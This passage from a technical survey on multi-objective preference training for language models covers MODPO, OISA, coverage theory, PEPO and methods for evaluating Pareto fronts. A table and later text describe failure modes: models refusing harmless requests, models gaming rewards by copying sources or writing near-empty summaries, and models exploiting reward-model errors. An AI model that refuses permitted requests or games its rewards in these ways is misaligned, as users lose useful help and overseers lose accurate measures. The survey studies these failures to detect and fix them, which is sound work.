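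A real language model has far more features. With 4,096 features, $\varrho$ rises to 6.1, and the theorem can't rule out any outcome, even with two well-covered datasets of 10,000 pairs each. Reducing $\varrho$ to 0.206 again would take almost 9 million pairs per dimension. The theorem is therefore more useful for showing which data would help than for certifying a trained model.

### OISA's three rounds

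Xiao and colleagues started from PromptMRG, a model trained on chest X-rays and radiologists' reports. Their three preference dimensions were automatic metrics that compare a generated report with the radiologist's. RadCliQ combines several similarity measures, and lower values are better. RadGraph F1 measures agreement on clinical findings, and GREEN penalises errors that could affect treatment.

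The model takes the weights as an input. Each round goes as follows:

1. For each metric, generate a report for every training image with all the weight on that metric.
2. Remove near-duplicates and group the remaining reports by disease labels.
3. In each group, mark the reports with the best scores as winners.
4. Pair each winner with a random lower-scoring report from the same group, usually written for a different image.
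5. Train on the 10,000 pairs for each metric in turn, using MODPO with varying weights.
6. Start the next round from the trained model.

The table shows results on test images from MIMIC-CXR, the dataset that also supplied the training images. For each metric, it gives the result with equal weights and with all the weight on that metric.

| Round | RadCliQ, equal | RadCliQ, all | RadGraph F1, equal | RadGraph F1, all | GREEN, equal | GREEN, all |
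|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 2.77 | 2.77 | 0.227 | 0.227 | 0.289 | 0.289 |
| 1 | 2.65 | 2.62 | 0.244 | 0.247 | 0.323 | 0.326 |
| 2 | 2.63 | 2.56 | 0.251 | 0.266 | 0.325 | 0.337 |
| 3 | 2.61 | 2.54 | 0.254 | 0.273 | 0.327 | 0.341 |

With equal weights, the first round produced most of the improvement. The loss from the compromise also grew, with the gap on RadGraph F1 widening from 0.003 to 0.019. On IU-Xray, a separate test-only dataset, the later rounds helped more. GREEN at equal weights rose from 0.457 to 0.467, 0.484 and then 0.512.

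After three rounds, the 230-million-parameter model outperformed the 7-billion-parameter MedVersa on IU-Xray but trailed it on MIMIC-CXR, on all three metrics in both cases. Xiao and colleagues used the same metrics to choose the winners and to evaluate the results, and they acknowledge that these metrics may not match what clinicians need.

These results are encouraging for repeated rounds of MODPO, but they don't test the theorem. Xiao and colleagues measured the quality of the winning reports, which scored better each round. They didn't measure coverage, which depends on how the two reports in a pair differ. The winners also come from fixed scores, so the labels lack the random variation that the lemma assumes. Xiao and colleagues also didn't compare OISA with three rounds of training on the original pairs, which would have separated the benefit of fresh data from that of longer training.

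### When fresh pairs improve coverage

Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, studied the benefit of fresh data for a single preference dimension. In each round, their version of DPO samples pairs of responses from the current policy, obtains new labels and trains on the labeled pairs. They prove that coverage improves with each round if each batch is large enough.

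Let $\rho_t$ be an upper bound on how far the parameters are from the ideal ones after round $t$, and $\kappa(\rho)$ the worst coverage at distance $\rho$. Their result has the form

$$\rho_{t+1}^2 = \frac{a}{M}\,\kappa(\rho_t),$$

where $a$ collects the other factors. Take their crude general limit, $\kappa(\rho)=e^{2\rho}$, and start at a distance of 2. If $a/M=0.01$, the distance falls to 0.74, 0.21 and 0.12. With a batch one tenth the size, it rises to 2.3 and then 3.3, so the guarantee is lost. Fresh data may still help in that case, but the theorem no longer implies it.

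When the batches are large enough, using fresh pairs can substantially reduce the number of pairs needed. To get within a distance $s$ of the ideal parameters, a method that uses only pairs from the initial policy needs on the order of $\kappa/s^2$ pairs in the worst case. The version with fresh pairs needs roughly the larger of $\rho_0^2/s^2$ and $\kappa\log(\rho_0/s)$. With $\kappa=1{,}000$, $\rho_0=5$ and $s=0.1$, the first method needs 100,000 pairs and the second needs about 3,900, ignoring constants and some logarithms.

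OISA samples reports with all the weight on one metric, whereas the theorem requires data that cover the policy for the user's weights. Each dimension's dataset would also need to be large enough for its own coverage problem.

Kim and colleagues also warn against using the previous round's policy as the new reference. The shifts away from the original model would then add up, so three perfect rounds at $\beta=0.5$ would be equivalent to one at $\beta\approx 0.17$. Xiao and colleagues describe replacing the reference each round, although their MODPO formula keeps the original model. If they did replace it, part of the later improvement may come from the weaker penalty. The weaker penalty probably doesn't explain all of the improvement, because a single round at $\beta=0.1$ scored worse than one at 0.5 on all seven metrics they tested.

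Choosing the pairs deliberately can reduce the dependence on the starting policy. Kim and colleagues propose drawing half of each batch from a fixed distribution designed to cover every direction of feature space. In their linear setting, two rounds are then enough. *Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning* (2025) instead adds a bonus for exploring responses that the data cover poorly. Its theorem bounds both the shortfall on the main objective and the violation of the constraint, whereas a bound on a weighted sum doesn't limit the violation directly.

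### How fast the shortfall falls with more pairs

OISA's bound shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt M$, so halving it takes four times as many pairs. With a KL penalty, a faster rate is possible. Suppose the learned weighted reward misjudges the gap between any two responses to a prompt by at most $\omega$. The trained policy is then the weighted optimum with each probability multiplied by the exponential of the error over $\beta$ and rescaled. Hoeffding's lemma, a standard inequality for bounded quantities, gives

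$$\varepsilon \le \frac{\omega^2}{8\beta}.$$

Since $\omega$ shrinks like $\sqrt{d/M}$, the shortfall shrinks like $d/(\beta M)$. In the gas question, an error of 0.155 in the weighted gap gives a bound of 0.006, close to the actual shortfall of 0.005.

Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, found the same rate for DPO on one dimension, assuming that rewards and the policies' log-probabilities are linear in known features. They give a rate of $\sqrt{d/M}$ for reinforcement learning on a learned reward. Ignoring constants and coverage, DPO has the smaller bound only when $M$ exceeds $d/\beta^2$, which is about 410,000 pairs with 4,096 features and $\beta=0.1$. At 10,000 pairs, the two expressions are 4.1 for DPO and 0.64 for reinforcement learning, on rewards that range from 0 to 1.

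The argument with $\omega$ uses only the learned reward, so it applies equally to reinforcement learning that reaches its optimum and doesn't show that DPO is inherently faster. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) also proves the faster rate for policies that maximise the learned, penalised objective without pessimism. The proof requires a condition on how well the data cover the responses.

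Nika and colleagues also consider rewards that aren't exactly linear, for which reinforcement learning has an extra error that more data can't remove. For DPO, a smaller $\beta$ can reduce this error but increases the $d/(\beta M)$ term.

### Protection against poorly covered responses

The fast rate has a condition that is hard to meet: $\omega$ must be small for every pair of possible responses, including responses that no good policy would give. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, compare two measures of coverage for one dimension. With $\pi_{\text{data}}$ for the distribution that produced the stored responses, the coverage of a single policy $\pi$ is

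$$C(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\sum_y \frac{\pi(y\mid x)^2}{\pi_{\text{data}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

All-policy coverage is the largest value of $C(\pi)$ over all policies. Suppose the data contain two good answers, each 49.5% of the time, and a bad one 1% of the time. A policy that always gives one of the good answers has a coverage of about 2, while all-policy coverage is 100. The guarantees for ordinary DPO depend on all-policy coverage, because DPO can come to favour the rare answer after a few misleading labels.

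Barla and colleagues' method, PEPO, divides the preference pairs among several small add-on models and trains each with a slightly modified DPO loss. When generating text, it scores each response by the lowest of the models' probabilities, after adjusting for their different scales. A response is therefore likely only if every model gives it a high probability. The resulting bound depends on the coverage of the comparison policy, written $C^*$. Two earlier methods have similar guarantees: χ²PO, which uses a stronger penalty than KL, and DPO+SFT, which adds supervised fine-tuning to the loss.

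| Method | Pairs needed for a shortfall of $\varepsilon$ grow like | Must know the data distribution? |
|---|---|---|
| PEPO | $C^* X A^2/\varepsilon^2$ | No |
| χ²PO | $(C^*)^2 X A/\varepsilon^2$ | Yes |
| DPO+SFT | $(C^*)^4 X A/\varepsilon^2$ | Yes, at least approximately |

$X$ is the number of prompts and $A$ the number of possible responses to each. The table leaves out logarithms and factors that grow exponentially with the reward range, and assumes that the developer doesn't know $C^*$ in advance. PEPO's theorem covers only finite lists of prompts and responses, while the other two methods also have guarantees for more general policies. With 1,000 possible responses, $A^2$ is a million, so PEPO's bound can't be used to guarantee a language model's performance either.

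The experiments give better reason to use it. Barla and colleagues trained models on UltraFeedback and compared their answers with those of the starting models on AlpacaEval 2. DPO's win rate rose during the first few epochs and then fell sharply, while PEPO's levelled off. Stopping DPO at its lowest validation loss didn't select its best version. At their best epochs, the three protected methods had these win rates:

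| Model | PEPO | χ²PO | DPO+SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.1% | 70.7% | 69.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 87.2% | 82.8% | 72.4% |

The standard errors are between 1.2 and 1.6 points, so PEPO's lead is unlikely to be due to chance. But UltraFeedback's responses come from many models, which violates the assumptions behind the other two methods.

PEPO must run several models for each token, and using too many hurts performance because each model trains on fewer pairs. With several preference dimensions, a developer could train a small ensemble for each margin reward in MODPO and use a cautious estimate from it. The estimate would have to be cautious about the weighted gap between responses, since a low estimate for one dimension alone could shift the policy towards the others.

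## Testing the combined policy

A score for the finished model combines the drops in performance caused by the weights on each preference dimension, the data and the training. To separate them, a developer needs other models for comparison and judges that were not used in training.

### A test procedure

1. Before training, set aside one group of prompts for testing and another for choosing checkpoints. Include prompts that expose shortcuts, such as harmless questions that sound dangerous.
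2. Train a single-dimension model for each dimension. Use the same reference policy, $\beta$, tuning effort and preference pairs for that dimension as for the combined policy.
3. Train the combined policy at several weightings, including some close to each extreme. Repeat the most important runs with at least three random seeds.
4. Sample answers from every model, including the reference policy, with the same settings. Score each dimension separately.
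5. Estimate each model's KL divergence from the reference, and compare models at equal divergence as well as at equal $\beta$.
6. Report the shortfall on each dimension, with an interval that reflects both the choice of prompts and the variation between training runs.

Testing a policy on only one dimension can miss a large drop on another. In experiments from *Swiss-Knife* (2026), which combines objectives during generation, MOD had the highest safety score (0.992) but a quality score of only 0.348, compared with 0.800 for the paper's own method.

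It also helps to score the single-dimension models on the dimensions they weren't trained for. In the mathematics experiment described earlier, Lu and Jiang found that a model trained only on clear layout got 13.4% of answers right, and one trained only on conciseness got none right. The model trained on all three rewards got 35.9% right.

Step 5 matters because a policy that moves further from the reference can earn more reward without making a better trade-off. In the example with short, balanced and long answers at $\beta = 1$, the KL divergence from the reference is 0.21 for the accuracy optimum and 0.03 for the equal-weights optimum. Their expected accuracy rewards differ by 0.44. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.38 for the equal-weights policy raises its divergence to 0.21 and narrows the gap to 0.34.

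Averaging $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over responses sampled from the policy at temperature 1 gives an estimate of the divergence. Other settings, such as always choosing the most likely token, change the distribution of responses and so give the wrong estimate.

Zhou and colleagues treated low KL divergence as an extra objective when comparing MODPO with reinforcement learning. They also compared MODPO with best-of-$n$, which samples $n$ responses and returns the one with the highest reward. They calculated best-of-$n$'s divergence as $\log n - (n-1)/n$ and chose $n$ to match MODPO's average divergence. At $\beta = 0.5$ this gave $n = 64$, a divergence of about 3.2. At $\beta = 0.1$ the matching $n$ was impractically large, so they used 128, which left best-of-$n$ closer to the reference model than MODPO was.

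For step 6, Tsoi and Dönmez calculated 95% intervals by resampling their 400 test prompts. These intervals account for variation from the choice of prompts, but not for variation between training runs.

An average of three runs has a wide 95% confidence interval, about 2.5 standard deviations either way if results are normally distributed across runs. Lu and Jiang's accuracy figures, with these intervals, are 53.5% ± 4 points for training on accuracy alone and 35.9% ± 12 points for training on all three rewards, which is still a clear difference. In their instruction-following task, helpfulness fell by 0.04 with a standard deviation of 0.03, so the interval for that change includes zero.

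### Estimating the shortfall

Write $\hat\pi_k$ for the trained single-dimension model, $\hat\pi_w$ for the combined policy and $\bar r_k$ for the average score that a judge gives on dimension $k$. The estimated shortfall is

$$\hat S_k = \big[\bar r_k(\hat\pi_k) - \bar r_k(\hat\pi_w)\big] - \beta\big[\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi_k\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) - \mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi_w\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\big].$$

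The judge's scores must be on the same scale as the reward that $\beta$ refers to. Otherwise, it is better to report the difference in scores and the two divergences separately.

This estimate is usually too low, because the single-dimension model also falls short of the true optimum. A negative value means the combined policy did better than the model trained for that dimension alone. The likely reasons are that the single-dimension model needed more training, the other dataset helped, or the judge made mistakes.

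The KL identity gives a second estimate without a separate judge. Sample responses from the combined policy and average

$$\beta \log \frac{\hat\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\hat\pi_k(y \mid x)}.$$

This average estimates the shortfall as measured by the single-dimension model's implicit reward. In the three-answer example, the average is 0.26 and the standard deviation is 0.74, so 400 responses give a 95% interval of about 0.19 to 0.33. Log-probabilities of long texts vary more, so real tests may need many more responses. The method can't show that the combined policy is better, because the expected value is never negative.

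People can also compare the two models' answers directly on one dimension. With 400 prompts, a win rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 5 points. The win rate is often the easiest result to interpret, although it leaves out the KL penalty.

When scores have no natural unit, a developer can report the share of each single-dimension improvement that the combined policy keeps. After OISA's third round on MIMIC-CXR, the policy with equal weights kept 70% of the improvement on RadCliQ, 59% on RadGraph F1 and 73% on GREEN. Xiao and colleagues used one shared network for all weightings. Models trained separately on each dimension might have improved more, which would make these shares smaller.

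None of these methods separates the compromise cost from the estimation cost. A developer can try to separate them by training the combined policy on different amounts of data and comparing each version with the same single-dimension model. Suppose the shortfall is 0.40 with 5,000 pairs and 0.33 with 10,000. If the part due to limited data shrinks in proportion to $1/M$, a shortfall of 0.26 would remain with unlimited data. If it shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt M$, only 0.16 would remain. Both rates appear in the theory, and the developer can't tell from two dataset sizes which one applies.

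The true shortfall usually can't be measured because nobody knows the true rewards. Held-out labels can test a reward model, but only on the kinds of responses that people have labelled. In an artificial test like Zhou and colleagues' relabelled version of BeaverTails, the rewards that determine the labels are known. Such a test can measure every source of loss, but it doesn't show that people would agree with the scores.

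### Pareto plots and hypervolume

A Pareto plot has one axis for each dimension and one point for each trained weighting. It is most useful when it also includes the reference policy and the single-dimension models, and when each point has error bars and a label giving its weighting and KL divergence.

Hypervolume, shown as the covered area in earlier tables, reduces a plot to one number. It is the area, or the volume with more than two dimensions, between the front and a chosen reference point $z$. *One Policy, Many Styles* (2026), a paper on humanoid control, defines it for points $p^1, \dots, p^N$ as

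$$\mathrm{HV} = \mathrm{volume}\Big(\bigcup_{i=1}^{N} [z, p^i]\Big),$$

where $[z, p^i]$ is the box with opposite corners at $z$ and $p^i$. Overlapping parts count once. With scores between 0 and 1 and $z$ at the origin, the hypervolume is the chance that at least one policy matches or beats a randomly chosen point on every dimension. The paper estimates it with 200,000 random points.

Suppose two methods have the following scores out of 100 for accuracy and completeness:

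| Weight on accuracy | Method A | Weighted score, A | Method B | Weighted score, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20, 90 | 90 | 40, 70 | 70 |
| 0.25 | 40, 70 | 62.5 | 50, 65 | 61.25 |
| 0.5 | 50, 50 | 50 | 60, 60 | 60 |
| 0.75 | 70, 40 | 62.5 | 65, 50 | 61.25 |
| 1 | 90, 20 | 90 | 70, 40 | 70 |

To calculate A's hypervolume from the origin, divide the area into vertical strips:

$$20\times 90 + 20\times 70 + 10\times 50 + 20\times 40 + 20\times 20 = 4{,}900.$$

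The same calculation gives B a hypervolume of 4,500. A's is larger, but someone who weights the objectives equally gets a score of 50 from A and 60 from B. Choosing one of A's other models would raise A's score only to 55.

The ranking also depends on the reference point $z$. If the untrained model scores 40 on both dimensions and the developer sets $z$ to those scores, A's hypervolume falls to 100 and B's to 500. Most of A's advantage came from policies that scored lower than the untrained model on one dimension.

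*A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) advises against hypervolume when users care about a weighted sum, because a policy can increase the hypervolume without being the best at any weighting. For example, A's middle policy adds 100 to the hypervolume measured from the origin, but at every weighting one of A's other policies has a higher weighted score. The guide recommends measuring users' utility instead.

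One such measure is expected utility, the average weighted score over the weightings that users are likely to request. It needs no reference point, as *On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, but it does need a distribution of weights. If the five weightings are equally common, A averages 71 and B 64.5, so the average still hides the problem at equal weights. The worst score over all weightings favours B, at 60 to A's 50. A developer who knows which weighting users want should report the scores at that weighting.

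*GraphAllocBench* (2026) warns that a policy can have a high hypervolume even if it comes close to the ideal front only some of the time, so hypervolume is a poor measure of how reliable the policy is on a single request. It also warns that raw hypervolumes can't be compared between problems with different numbers of objectives. *Pareto Conditioned Networks* (2022) notes that when there are many objectives, adding or removing a single point can change the hypervolume drastically, especially if the point is near an extreme.

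### Five failures and their signs

| Failure | Sign | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weights change nothing | Scores barely move, or move out of order, as the weights change | Training covered too few weightings, or one reward has a much larger scale | Train on more extreme weightings and rescale the rewards |
| A dimension falls below the reference | Its score is below the reference policy's by more than the margin of error | Responses with a high weighted reward do badly on this dimension, or the generated text is faulty | Read the text first, then raise the dimension's weight or set a minimum |
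| The model copies its source | Factuality and completeness rise together, with long word-for-word matches | Copied text satisfies both rewards | Add relevance or overall preference as a dimension and penalise long matches |
| The model refuses too much | Harmlessness rises along with refusals of harmless requests | A refusal earns a high harmlessness reward on almost any prompt | Add harmless prompts to the training data and score refusals of them as unhelpful |
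| Length passes for quality | Quality scores rise with word count | The labels or the judge favour long answers | Compare answers of similar length and add conciseness as a dimension |

If changing the weights has little effect on the policy, comparing the single-dimension models can help show whether this is a failure. If those models don't differ from each other, the dimensions may agree. If they do differ, the range of training weights is a likely cause. In tests by Lee and colleagues, the front for humour and helpfulness collapsed when training used mostly balanced weightings and recovered when it used mostly extreme ones. *MATO* (2026) reports that some training-free methods had strong scores but badly spread fronts, possibly because they put all the preferences into one prompt.

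*One Model for All* (2026) judges control by whether the scores follow the order of the weights. *Swiss-Knife* measures this with a rank correlation but acknowledges that seven weightings are too few to test each dimension separately. With seven points, the correlation has to reach about 0.79 to be significant at the 5% level. Rank correlation also ignores how much the scores change, so a score that rises steadily from 70 to 71 has a perfect correlation. Developers should therefore report the range of scores as well. The spacing of the policies also matters. In the same experiments, rewarded soups put five of seven policies on the front, but they were clumped together.

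When a dimension falls below the reference, the covariance rule can help show whether the rewards caused the drop. A simpler check, done before training, is to score the reference model's answers on both dimensions and calculate the correlation between the scores. On HelpSteer, Tsoi and Dönmez found correlations of 0.98 between helpfulness and correctness and 0.91 between helpfulness and coherence, and MODPO improved both dimensions in each pair. On UltraFeedback, the correlations were between 0.81 and 0.88, but the second dimension always fell. When a dimension falls despite a high correlation, it is worth inspecting the text.

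In this case, more than 95% of the answers from some models repeated a four-word sequence. The repetition penalty roughly halved the average answer length and raised UltraFeedback scores by 0.10 to 0.15 on both dimensions, while HelpSteer scores barely changed. Running this check on every model, including the reference, separates faults in generation from the effects of the weights.

Even if the text is sound, raising the weight may not be enough. Lu and Jiang's automatic reweighting also helped in programming, but it neither prevented nor reversed the collapse in summary coverage. Faithfulness rose as those summaries shrank, because an almost empty summary contains few claims that could be wrong. Some MODPO models used the opposite shortcut, copying whole source passages. Measuring length and overlap with the source would reveal both shortcuts.

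Refusals are easiest to detect with prompts that need no refusal. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a user has accidentally kicked a classmate and pretended nothing happened. RACO gave useful advice with harmlessness weights of both 0.5 and 0.8. A few hundred such prompts could establish a refusal rate, which one example can't do.

### How published studies scored their policies

In MODPO's question-answering study, the public reward models that supplied the margins in training also scored the results. Zhou and colleagues left best-of-$n$ out of the main comparison as an unfair oracle, because it would select answers using the same models that scored them. The trained policies have a milder version of this problem, since they may have learned to exploit mistakes in those reward models.

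The comparison between MODPO and reinforcement learning is more trustworthy than the size of the improvements. Both methods were trained with the public reward models. For overall preference, reinforcement learning maximised a learned reward that was apparently also used in the evaluation, while MODPO learned from the labels. Any advantage from this overlap should have gone to reinforcement learning, but MODPO still did better. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that they did no human evaluation, so we can't conclude from the scores that people would prefer MODPO's answers.

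They also tested checkpoints every 0.1 epochs and plotted only those on a front. Choosing the best results from noisy measurements makes a front look better than it is. Among ten equally good checkpoints with independent errors, the best score would be about 1.5 standard deviations too high on average. The errors of successive checkpoints are probably correlated, which would reduce this bias. The bias affects both methods, so it casts more doubt on how high the fronts are than on which front is higher.

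OISA's evaluation is more circular, because it uses the same metrics to choose the winning reports and to measure the final results. Xiao and colleagues report four other metrics, but these aren't independent checks. Three of them are BLEU or BERTScore metrics, and RadCliQ is built partly from BLEU and BERTScore. OISA also uses BERTScore to help choose which reports to keep, and sorts those reports into disease groups with CheXbert, the tool used to compute the fourth metric. The results are good evidence that OISA improves the metrics it trains on, including on a dataset it did not train on, but weak evidence of clinical benefit. Showing clinical benefit would require radiologists to compare reports without knowing which model wrote them.

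For RACO's safety experiment, Chen and colleagues told the GPT-5.1 judge to put harmlessness first at every weighting. This instruction suits a policy with a helpfulness weight of 0.2 much better than one with a weight of 0.8. Suppose one answer scores 8 for helpfulness and 4 for harmlessness, and another scores 5 and 7. With a helpfulness weight of 0.8, the first answer has the higher weighted score (7.2 to 5.4), but a judge that puts harmlessness first would choose the second.

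The win rates at a helpfulness weight of 0.2 are therefore the most relevant to what the user asked for, and they include three of RACO's six results below 50%. The win rates at 0.8 show which answers a safety-minded judge prefers, not which policy follows the weights better. Zhou and colleagues' GPT evaluation avoided this problem by using a separate prompt for each dimension.

Chen and colleagues' Pareto plots deserve more weight than these win rates. They show separate scores for helpfulness and harmlessness, from reward models that RACO did not use in training, and they include the model before preference training, so a fall on either dimension is visible. Small models based on GPT-2 and BART judged the summaries. They may miss errors in text from much more capable models, so stronger judges or people need to confirm those results.
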